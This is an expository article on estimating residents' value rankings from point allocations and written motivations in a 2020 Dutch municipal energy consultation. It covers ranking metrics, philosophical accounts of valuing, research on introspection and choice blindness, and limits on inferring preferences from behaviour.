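# Estimating a Person's Value Preferences from Choices and Stated Motivations, and Testing the Rankings

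## Value rankings and how they are compared

Value preferences estimation means working out how important each of several values is to a person, from the choices they make and the reasons they give. Someone might install solar panels for the sake of sustainability, to save money, for both reasons, or for neither. The choice alone doesn't show which, but a written explanation may. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce methods that combine choices with explanations, and tries them on a Dutch energy consultation. Residents' reasons matter for policy because a council that knows only that they favour a solar subsidy cannot tell whether they would still favour it if panels stopped paying for themselves.

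In this field, a value is a standard, such as self-determination or cost-effectiveness, that a person uses to justify choices. A person's value preferences are the relative importance they give to the values on a list, and a value ranking is the list put in order of that importance. The usage comes from psychology. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Shalom Schwartz (2023) attributes six features to values: they are beliefs tied to feelings, refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, are ordered by importance, and guide action through their relative importance. The last two features are the reason for ranking values. In Schwartz's example, going to church may promote tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and self-direction, so the relative importance a person gives these values predicts whether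 they go.

Value preferences differ from preferences over options, meaning the alternatives a person can support, such as policies. Two residents can back the same policy despite opposite value rankings, or share a ranking but back different policies because they disagree about what the policies would do. Liscio and colleagues place the task of estimating value preferences within descriptive ethics, the study of the principles that people actually follow. A ranking can record that a resident puts cost-effectiveness above nature, but whether the resident ought to do so is a question for normative theories such as utilitarianism.

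*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides value inference into identification (which values matter in a context), estimation (how each person prioritises them) and aggregation (how the individual priorities combine for a society). In its example, a hypothetical participant called Amber joins a debate on COVID-19 rules, and her estimated ranking differs noticeably from the collective one. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute how the collective ranking was put together. The cause of an odd-looking ranking can therefore lie outside the estimation step.

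### General lists and lists from one debate

The best-known general list is Schwartz's ten basic values. He derived them from three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones and tested them with a 57-item questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries.

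| Ten basic values | Goal | Values in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
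| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Commitment to inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and tradition, tend to conflict. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, which researchers may divide into as many values as suits them. This complicates ranking, because the result depends on how they divide it. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which societal security strongly predicted the belief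 that immigration has bad consequences, while personal security did not predict it. Ranking security as a single value would have hidden this difference.

Other researchers prefer a list of values drawn from the debate being studied. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues consider general lists too generic for practical use, and note that someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. The list for the Dutch consultation was cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. "Leadership" there means that somebody takes charge of making the energy system sustainable, which has no obvious place on Schwartz's circle. Liscio and Murukannaiah (2022), who developed a method called Axies for identifying the values relevant to a single context, found that such values work better than general ones for annotation, which means labelling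 texts with the values they express.

Schwartz makes a good argument on the other side, that survey items tied to a situation partly measure the situation. A widely used scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A ranking over five energy values may therefore serve a council well for its energy plan, but it is weaker evidence about what the same residents will want in ten years. Liscio and colleagues justify the interest in values partly on the grounds that values are stable over time, and they support this by citing Schwartz,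 whose work concerns basic values.

### Questionnaires, choices and text

Evidence about people's values traditionally comes from questionnaires. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the four that Schwartz developed. In the oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract items from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The other three are versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 21, 40 and 57 items. Each item briefly describes a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents mark how much that person is like them, so they don't have to name their own values.

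These questionnaires ask everyone the same questions, so researchers can test them on a large scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the newest version to 9,590 people in China and found that it consistently measured the 19 values. Their weakness is that the questions name no context. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues also argue that direct questions often yield hypothetical answers that do not match behaviour. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Schwartz lists studies in which questionnaire scores relate as expected to choices such as voting, consumer purchases and medical specialty. Their criticism has more force when someone uses a general score to explain one particular decision. Short questionnaires are also noisy for individuals. The 21-item version has about two items per value, and its average reliability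 is only 0.57 (alpha, a measure of how closely the items for one value agree, with a maximum of 1).

Choices are useful because they concern something concrete, but several values can lie behind a single choice, as in the solar-panel example. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic priorities from particular opinions. He gives the example of a person who names free speech as the country's most important goal. Most people who give this answer are presumably tolerant and intellectually open, but it might also come from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

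The great strength of text is that people can state their reasons directly, provided they know and report them. Its weakness is that readers disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people each rated 30 social media posts for Schwartz's 19 values. Raters of a post about invisible disabilities all saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they differed widely on whether it expressed humility. Across all posts, the average Spearman correlation between two raters was 0.201, where 1 means identical order, even after training and a qualifying test.

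### Strict rankings, ties and values that resist comparison

In the formal definition that Liscio and colleagues use, a person ranks one of any two values at least as high as the other. The ranking is also transitive, so if nature ranks at least as high as cooperation, and cooperation at least as high as leadership, then nature ranks at least as high as leadership. Two values are tied if each ranks at least as high as the other. A strict ranking has no ties.

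Psychologists have long argued over whether to make people produce strict rankings. Milton Rokeach's survey asked respondents to rank each of two sets of 18 values, on the theory that people must also choose between values in life. Ratings allow ties, and respondents often rate nearly everything as important. To obtain priorities from ratings, researchers subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who rates three values 6, 5 and 4 then gets the same scores (1, 0 and −1) as someone who rates them 4, 3 and 2.

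The evidence does not favour forced rankings as clearly as Rokeach's theory would suggest. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same participants rank and rate 42 values, and concluded that ratings were more valid. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two formats using data from the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States. The formats gave a similar order of values for the sample as a whole, but a different structure of individual differences. The choice of format may therefore matter much more for ranking one person's values than for estimating a population average. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) proposes a method for values so popular that people give them all the same rating.

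Two values can also be incomparable, which a tie does not capture. A resident may feel unable to weigh a cheap wind farm against an unspoilt horizon. If the two mattered exactly equally, making the wind farm slightly cheaper would settle the choice, so a resident who remains just as torn does not value them equally. A total order cannot record this and must show either a tie or a preference the resident does not hold. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge the problem but use total orders as an initial step, because partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, are hard to combine fairly.

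Missing evidence also creates ties. If a resident writes only one sentence, about costs, a simple count of mentions ranks the other four values equally, although the resident may have firm views about them. A reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell whether the resident considers the tied values equally important or did not mention them.

### Kemeny distance, Spearman correlation and kappa

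The Kemeny distance counts disagreements between two rankings, pair by pair. For each ranking, write x = 1 if value j stands above value k, −1 if it stands below, and 0 if they tie. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rankings' x-scores, over all ordered pairs:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ − yⱼₖ|

Each pair of values appears twice in the sum, once in each direction, so the sum is halved. A pair that the two rankings place in opposite order then adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one of the rankings adds 1. Five values form ten pairs, so the distance is 20 between a strict ranking and its reverse, and 10 between a strict ranking and a complete tie.

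The Spearman correlation compares positions instead of pairs. For strict rankings of n values, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. With five values, this reduces to 1 − Σd²/20. Tied values each get the average of the positions they occupy, and the correlation is computed from those averages. The following examples all use A > B > C > D > E as the reference ranking.

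| Compared ranking | Kemeny distance | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D > E | 0 | 1 |
| A = B > C > D > E | 1 | 0.97 |
| B > A > C > D > E | 2 | 0.9 |
| E > B > C > D > A | 14 | −0.6 |
| E > D > C > B > A | 20 | −1 |
| A = B = C = D = E | 10 | undefined |

The complete tie in the last row is at distance 10 from every strict ranking of five values, which is also the average distance between the reference and a strict ranking picked at random. A method that ties all the values therefore does as well, on average, as one that guesses, and it never produces the large distances that a bad guess can.

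The Spearman correlation is undefined when a rater gives every value the same score, because the scores don't vary. Epstein and colleagues ran into this with posts that express hardly any values. If two raters both give zero to all 19 values, they agree perfectly, but the pair drops out of the analysis. If each rater finds just one value in a post, and they find different ones, the correlation is about −0.05, although they agree on the other 17. Epstein and colleagues chose the measure anyway because it ignores differences in how people use a rating scale and compares relative order. They advise using the results to compare methods, not as absolute grades.

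Both measures also treat all swaps of neighbouring ranks alike. Swapping the top two values changes each measure as much as swapping the bottom two, even if a policy-maker cares only about the top. Similarly, swapping power and achievement, which are close on Schwartz's circle, has the same effect as swapping stimulation and tradition.

Kappa measures how much two judges agree when sorting items into categories, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two readers decide whether each of 100 motivations expresses cooperation, and they agree on 86. If each says yes half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is very common. If each reader says yes to 90 of the 100, it rises to 82%, and the same 86 agreements give a kappa of only 0.22.

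Two readers who judged pairs of values for participants in the Dutch consultation reached a kappa of 0.247. Liscio and colleagues describe this as "fair" agreement, following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. That label is conventional and does not show whether readers who agree this much can serve as a standard for someone else's values.

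## Do stated motivations reveal values?

Estimating people's values from their stated motivations requires some reason to think that what they write shows what they value. The researchers who analysed the Dutch consultation, most of them at Delft University of Technology, rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something consists partly in treating facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. If he is right, residents' values should appear in their explanations of why they chose a policy.

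### Valuing and desiring

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, restates an account from the essay "Valuing" (2010) that distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Someone can believe that opera is valuable and take no interest in it. A person who values opera believes this too, and also feels certain emotions about it, regards those emotions as deserved, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action "in relevant deliberative contexts". A resident who values the Frisian landscape would be upset to see it spoilt, would think that reaction appropriate, and would count a wind farm's effect on the horizon as a reason against building it there.

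Other philosophers reduce valuing to a kind of desire. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, quotes Lewis's account of valuing itself, that "valuing is just desiring to desire". A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking in this sense.

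Liscio and colleagues reject the reduction of valuing to desire. In their example, valuing someone's leadership skills means recognising them as something positive, without desiring them for oneself. This counts against a crude version of the desire view, but Lewis could probably reply that the relevant desire is for skilled people to lead. The difference between the theories matters for estimation mainly because they would require different evidence. People explaining a policy choice mostly give reasons, and may never mention their desires about their own desires.

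*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the Dutch study, illustrates Scheffler's account with Alice, who values online privacy. When she and her friends discuss people who share sensitive pictures with large groups, she can be expected to bring up privacy. Yet she posts a photo from her own conference presentation, because in that case she puts social recognition first. She still values privacy, since she treats it as a reason, but here another reason outweighs it. Siebert and colleagues add that if she never treated privacy as relevant to any decision, she probably would not value it.

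Tenen points out that Scheffler's account concerns noninstrumental valuing, which means valuing something other than as a means to an end. The account fits nature and landscape well but cost-effectiveness less well, because people usually want a project to be cost-effective so that the money can go to other things. Tenen proposes that valuing one thing for the sake of another also involves being prone to see reasons, but that these reasons depend on a desire for the first thing to contribute to the second. A resident who mentions costs may therefore value cost-effectiveness for the sake of low household bills or other public services, and a ranking that lists only "cost-effectiveness" does not distinguish the two.

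### The steps from a motivation to a ranking

The estimation methods combine Scheffler's account with further assumptions. Written out as an argument, the inference runs as follows:

1. The person made the choice by deliberating about their values.
2. The values that influenced the choice appear in the motivation, and the values in the motivation influenced the choice.
3. A value that the motivation mentions is more important to the person than one that it does not mention.
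4. Therefore, the motivation reveals at least part of the person's value ranking.

Siebert and colleagues treat premise 1 as conditional, so that a motivation will show a person's value preferences if the choice comes from deliberation over them. They do not test whether the residents deliberated. Scheffler's account cannot establish this either, because it describes what people are disposed to do when they deliberate but not how often they deliberate.

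His account partly supports premise 2. If people treat the things they value as reasons, and report their reasons fully and correctly, then their values will appear in their stated motivations. Whether people report their reasons this way is a question for psychology.

Scheffler's account does not support premise 3. In Marshall's interview *death afterlife justice and value*, Scheffler describes the reasons involved in valuing as "pro tanto", meaning that each counts in favour of an action but other reasons can outweigh it. A resident who counts the landscape as a reason may still give it more or less weight than cost. Scheffler does allow that things matter to different degrees. He asks his audience to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths, and suggests that many projects, such as cancer research, would then become less important to them. He means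 that their reasons for pursuing a project would seem weaker, and that they would be less emotionally invested in it and less convinced of its worth. All three differ from mentioning the project less often.

Premise 3 can also lead to contradictions when we apply it to several motivations from the same person. Siebert and colleagues describe someone who gives leadership as the motivation for one option and self-determination for another, when both values are relevant to both options. The first motivation implies that leadership ranks higher, and the second implies the reverse. Siebert and colleagues conclude that their initial assumption about which values matter for which option was wrong for this person, and one of their methods corrects it. An equally natural reading is that each value was the main consideration for one option, and that the person has not said which matters more overall.

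### What an unmentioned value shows

One of the Delft methods relies on the assumption that a resident's motivation for choosing an option mentions every value that influenced the choice. When the resident's choices rank an unmentioned value above a mentioned one, the method therefore treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option.

However, people leave out things they value for many reasons. They may be in a hurry, think a point too obvious to write down, or prefer not to admit that they are worried about the price of their house. Most people take for granted that humanity will continue after they die, and Scheffler argues in his lectures that much of what they care about depends on this. Yet a resident who writes about the energy system of 2050 is unlikely to add that she wants there to be people in 2050. Tenen similarly argues that people can value the wiring in their refrigerator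 without thinking about it, provided that they would see a reason to repair it if it broke. Both philosophers define valuing in terms of dispositions, and a person can have a disposition without expressing it in a particular piece of writing.

Silence about a value is usually weaker evidence than a mention of it. Suppose that, before reading a resident's motivation, we think there is a 50% chance that nature influenced her choice. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented rates of mentioning to show how much a mention or silence should change that probability.

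| Chance of mentioning nature if it influenced the choice | Chance of mentioning it if it did not | Probability of influence after a mention | Probability of influence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |

In the first row, a mention raises the probability from 50% to 92%, while silence lowers it only to 30%. If people write less, as in the second row, silence lowers it even less. Mention and silence are equally informative in the third row, where people nearly always mention what influenced them. A mention changes the odds more than silence does whenever the chance of a mention if nature influenced the choice, plus the chance if it didn't, is less than 100%. If people often cite nature when it did not influence them, as in the last row, a mention also raises the probability much less.

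The motivations in the Dutch consultation were sparse. Liscio and colleagues report that 876 of the 1,376 participants wrote at least one, 3,229 in total. The annotation counts in Siebert and colleagues add up to 2,098 mentions of the five values, so more than a third of the motivations mention none of them. Participants who wrote motivations mentioned, on average, at most 2.4 of the five values across everything they wrote. A method that ranks mentioned values above unmentioned ones therefore has to infer much of the typical participant's ranking from what they did not write.

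Silence becomes more informative when it persists. If Alice never mentions privacy in years of conversations about social media, that is good evidence that she does not value it, and Siebert and colleagues draw this conclusion in just such a case. A single text box gives her only one opportunity to mention privacy, so her silence there is weaker evidence. The same problem affects any profile of a person who has never raised a topic.

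### Do people know their own reasons?

Stated motivations raise a different problem, because people can be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many psychology experiments and concluded that people often cannot report accurately on what influenced their judgements. They argued that people explain their own behaviour using everyday theories about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the mental process that produced it. These explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

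Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a manipulation changed what people did but not what they said. In a 1969 experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues, participants received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then had to repeat it. Some heard that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was mostly just curious. The second group learned faster the second time and reacted less to the shocks physically. The researchers' explanation was that these participants had justified taking part by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain than the first group. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the investigators behind experiments of this kind to ask how closely reports and behaviour correlated. Only three still had the data and could supply the correlations, which were all close to zero.

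Another experiment in the review, by Bem and McConnell (1970), is closer to a consultation because it involved writing. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely moved towards the position in the essay. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along. Writing a motivation might similarly change a resident's view of the issue without the resident noticing.

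These results don't apply directly to energy policy, because the experimenters generally chose influences that participants were unlikely to recognise, whereas costs and wind turbines are in plain view. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real influences are both noticeable and plausible. Their theory also predicts that when residents err, they will cite whichever value the description of an option makes plausible. The Dutch counts fit this prediction. Of 458 mentions of leadership, 349 occur in motivations for the option "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you", and 305 of 391 mentions of self-determination occur in motivations for "Inhabitants do it themselves". But the counts would look much the same whether residents chose these options because of those values or took the reason from the title.

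Critics have challenged Nisbett and Wilson's argument from the start, and a reanalysis of data from one of the supporting experiments found clear evidence that participants did have access to their reasons. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, and did not give its position as the reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies to this example, arguing that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or remembering. A person might thus be aware of deciding without knowing what caused the decision. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it gives little support to estimating values from stated motivations. A ranking depends on what influenced the choice, and participants in the Dutch consultation wrote their motivations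 after dividing their points, so they had to remember or reconstruct their reasons.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own experiments offered a way to continue it by comparing what individual people said with what they had chosen.

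In the first of these, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap on the spot in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no more likely to detect the swap when the faces were dissimilar, but somewhat more likely when they had unlimited time to choose.

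Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, found no difference between explanations of real and false choices in emotion, detail or certainty. Some participants justified the false choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it cannot have been their reason. Psychologists call this kind of sincere but invented explanation confabulation. Other participants praised the woman's smile even though the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn, so some trace of the original reason had survived. For value estimation, this means that confidence and detail do not make a stated motivation more likely to be genuine.

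Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. The same research group later swapped samples of foods and scents after people had chosen between them, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions, and reports that in earlier work many people missed the manipulation even when researchers accounted for attention and engagement. Vogel (2024) combined the method with the study of the brain in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*.

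It is less clear how far this counts against motivations stated in a consultation. The experiments show that people can produce convincing reasons for choices they did not make, but not how often people invent reasons for choices that nobody has tampered with. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical possibility that confabulation is the norm, but do not claim to have established it. Few people have worked out why they find one face more attractive than another, whereas a resident may have argued about wind turbines for years. The comparison with faces seems fairer for an option the resident may know nothing about, such as turning the municipality into a battery for the Netherlands.

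Even an invented reason may be evidence of a person's values. A resident who cites the landscape to defend a choice presumably thinks it is a good reason for choosing a policy, even if it played no part in the original choice. On Scheffler's account, treating the landscape as a reason is one component of valuing it. Confabulation therefore weakens the claim that a value influenced the choice more than it weakens the claim that the person holds that value. However, residents may still give reasons they expect the council to respect, whether or not they find those reasons convincing themselves.

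### Intuition and the gap between values and action

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged the assumption that deliberation comes first. In his social intuitionist model (2001), people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and reason afterwards, mostly to justify the judgement to others. If residents choose energy policies this way, premise 1 is false in most cases. The conclusion might still be true, because an intuition can express a value. Someone who recoils from a picture of turbines on the Frisian horizon and then writes about the landscape has explained the reaction correctly without having deliberated. Such reactions are to be expected on Scheffler's account, in which emotions are part of valuing.

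In a footnote responding to Haidt, Liscio and colleagues write that they do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions, and that they focus on valuing as a deliberative process in order to support and legitimise participation. This is a sensible answer if the council wants to know which reasons residents are prepared to give in public, since those reasons deserve a hearing in a democratic debate however residents arrived at them. But Liscio and colleagues also want to describe the principles residents actually follow, and hope that value rankings will inform similar decisions in the future. For those purposes, it matters whether the stated reasons influenced the choice.

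People also fail to act on values they sincerely hold, which researchers call the value-action gap. A person may care about the climate and still fly because it is cheap. Liscio and colleagues list this gap as one possible reason a participant's choices and motivations conflict, along with differing assumptions about which values drive a choice and errors in reading the text. When the two conflict, their methods prioritize the motivation, which is right if the choice fell short of the person's values but wrong if the person exaggerated those values in writing.

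The consultation cannot show which of these happened, because it did not observe residents acting on their values. They divided 100 points among policies and gave up nothing by doing so. In this respect the points are closer to a stated opinion than to the purchase of solar panels, and a resident whose points and motivation both favour nature may still object to a higher bill. The result may describe residents' views on policy well, but the agreement between points and text is weak evidence about the value-action gap.

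Philosophers also disagree about what to conclude when words and actions diverge. Tenen imagines a student who judges that it would be best to study in the library but has no desire to, and goes to a party instead. Tenen concludes that the student does not value the library for the sake of studying, because this kind of valuing requires a desire as well as a judgement. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) discusses a larger case, in which people's behaviour suggests that they care much less about future generations than about present ones. Scheffler argues from the asteroid example that they value the future even more, without realising it. If he is right, people can hold an important value that neither their behaviour nor their ordinary self-description reveals.

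### Why choices alone are not enough

One way to avoid these problems is to ignore what people write and infer their preferences only from what they choose. Economists call these revealed preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choices cannot determine people's preferences without further assumptions, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it.

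Suppose a resident gives 60 of her 100 points to the option under which inhabitants do it themselves. She may value self-determination and have chosen accordingly. She may also care about none of the options and habitually divide points this way, or dislike self-determination and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same division of points.

In the formal version, a reward function R records how much a person wants each outcome, and a planner p turns R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, for instance one that ignores R and always produces π. The proof assumes the observer already knows how the person would behave in every situation, so collecting more choices does not help. Let −p be the planner that treats every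 reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a person with planner p who wants R behaves identically to a person with planner −p who wants the exact opposite. If R represents a strict ranking of five values, −R represents the reversed ranking, which is at the maximum Kemeny distance of 20 from the original.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the upside-down one, in which a resident always acts against her own wishes, even though it seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the upside-down explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. Explanations in which the person wants nothing are among the simplest of all. A realistic account of human wants and biases is probably much longer,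 though they offer this only as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. A poor assumption can do harm. In an experiment they cite, some web users clicked more because they could not find the information they wanted, so a system that treated clicks as preferences would have made the problem worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational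 behaviour can reveal additional information about what someone wants if the model of the irrationality is correct. Wrongly assuming that the person is rational can give a worse estimate than ignoring the behaviour.

The theorem means that a ranking computed from choices is only as good as the assumption that people choose in line with their values. Siebert and colleagues make this assumption in their choice-only method. Choices can still be useful evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inferring preferences from them is often a good enough approximation.

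Liscio and colleagues present motivations as part of their answer to this problem. Motivations help because residents who divide their points identically for different reasons will usually write different things. But writing is also behaviour, so the mathematics applies to choices and text together as much as to choices alone. A resident could misreport every value. Using motivations therefore replaces the assumption that people choose well with premise 2, that they report their reasons more or less correctly. A practical advantage of this premise is that researchers can go back and ask people about their reasons. Even so, Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating people's judgements about themselves as final, and cite a 1983 survey study in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

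## Turning choices and motivations into a ranking

The Delft researchers developed their estimation methods on data from an online consultation held from 10 April to 17 May 2020 in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Dutch province of Friesland. The Netherlands aimed to generate about half of its energy sustainably by 2030, and the municipality wanted to know what mattered to residents before planning its contribution. The consultation used Participatory Value Evaluation, a method from Delft University of Technology in which people divide points among policy options and explain their choices in writing.

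*1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020) reports that 1,376 residents each had 100 points to divide among six options for their municipality's future energy policy. Forty-five residents helped to shape the options, which were meant to provoke reactions and were not actual plans of the municipality.

| Option | Average points | Participants who gave it no points |
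|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you | 31.59 | 160 |
| 2. Inhabitants do it themselves | 23.36 | 275 |
| 3. The market determines what is coming | 9.93 | 611 |
| 4. Large-scale energy generation in a small number of places | 16.17 | 380 |
| 5. Betting on storage (becoming the battery of the Netherlands) | 13.89 | 402 |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier in the Netherlands | 5.05 | 800 |

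These averages come from Spruit and Mouter. Liscio and colleagues give slightly lower averages, but the order of the options is the same. Their averages add up to only 92.84, and they don't explain why.

After dividing their points, participants could write a motivation for each option they had given points to. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations. The other 500 wrote none, so researchers have only their points. Participants could also describe their worries in response to a separate question, but the estimation methods do not use those answers.

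Participants could also compare the options in a table that listed each option's goal, who would be in charge, who would pay, who would benefit and how many places would be affected. They were therefore thinking about costs, leadership and the landscape before they wrote anything, which may have led some to cite them.

The participants were not typical of the area. Among those who answered the background questions, 62% had higher education, compared with 26% in the province, and 45% generated their own sustainable energy, while 13% of the municipality's households had solar panels. Spruit and Mouter suspect that "Inhabitants do it themselves" is somewhat less popular among residents in general. The list of values also came from the participants' texts, so the same bias may have made self-determination more prominent.

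### From free text to five values

*Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020) describes how four annotators identified the values in the motivations. They started without a fixed list and labelled anything that seemed related to a value. This produced 589 different labels, of which 121 occurred at least three times. The annotators grouped these into 17 values with the help of existing lists, including Schwartz's. They then tried these values on batches of 100 motivations, discussed the difficult cases and added one more value. After three batches they considered the list of 18 complete.

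The annotators often disagreed about which values a motivation expressed. Their average kappa was 0.42, and leadership (0.58) was among the values they agreed on most. Kaptein suggests that one reason was that some annotators were stricter than others. Some might record a value when they were 70% sure of it, and others only at 90%. All the methods below treat the annotations as correct, so these disagreements carry over into the rankings.

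Liscio and colleagues kept five of the 18 values:

- Cost-effectiveness: money must be well spent and projects must be profitable.
- Nature and landscape: nature matters, and the Frisian landscape should be preserved.
- Leadership: someone, often the municipality, must take charge and provide clarity.
- Cooperation: residents, groups and organisations should work together.
- Self-determination: residents should be able to make their own decisions on renewable energy and carry them out.

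Liscio and colleagues required a value to have at least 250 mentions, and six values did. One of these was necessity, the view that certain technical steps are needed for sustainable energy. It was the fourth most frequent, with 431 mentions, but they excluded it as poorly formulated and not comparable with the others. That seems right, since someone can call a step necessary without saying what it is necessary for. But the exclusion affects option 5. Necessity is first in Spruit and Mouter's list of the most common values in the motivations for storage, because participants saw storage less as a choice than as a precondition for the energy transition. A resident who supports storage because the grid needs it has given a clear reason that corresponds to none of the five remaining values.

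The cut-off also removed the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which had 185 mentions. Fairness was much more prominent in the answers about worries, where 14% of those who wrote something raised it, and concern about fairness is one of the consultation's six main conclusions. A ranking of the five values, which together account for 47% of all annotations, cannot show that concern. Liscio and colleagues present their experiment as a simplified demonstration, not a full analysis of what residents value, and their methods would work with a longer list.

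### The value-option matrix

Getting from points to values requires knowing which values each option involves. Liscio and colleagues record this in a value-option matrix, which has a one where a value is relevant to an option and a zero where it is not. They enter a one if the annotators found the value in at least 20 motivations for that option across all participants. Each cell below shows the entry, followed by the number of annotations in brackets.

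| Value | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
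| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

This is the 2025 version of the matrix. The version Siebert and colleagues published in 2022 differs in one cell, which marks cooperation as relevant to option 4 despite having only 17 annotations.

Everyone starts with this same matrix, and two of the methods then change it to fit the individual. Liscio and colleagues chose a common starting point to make the effect of these changes visible.

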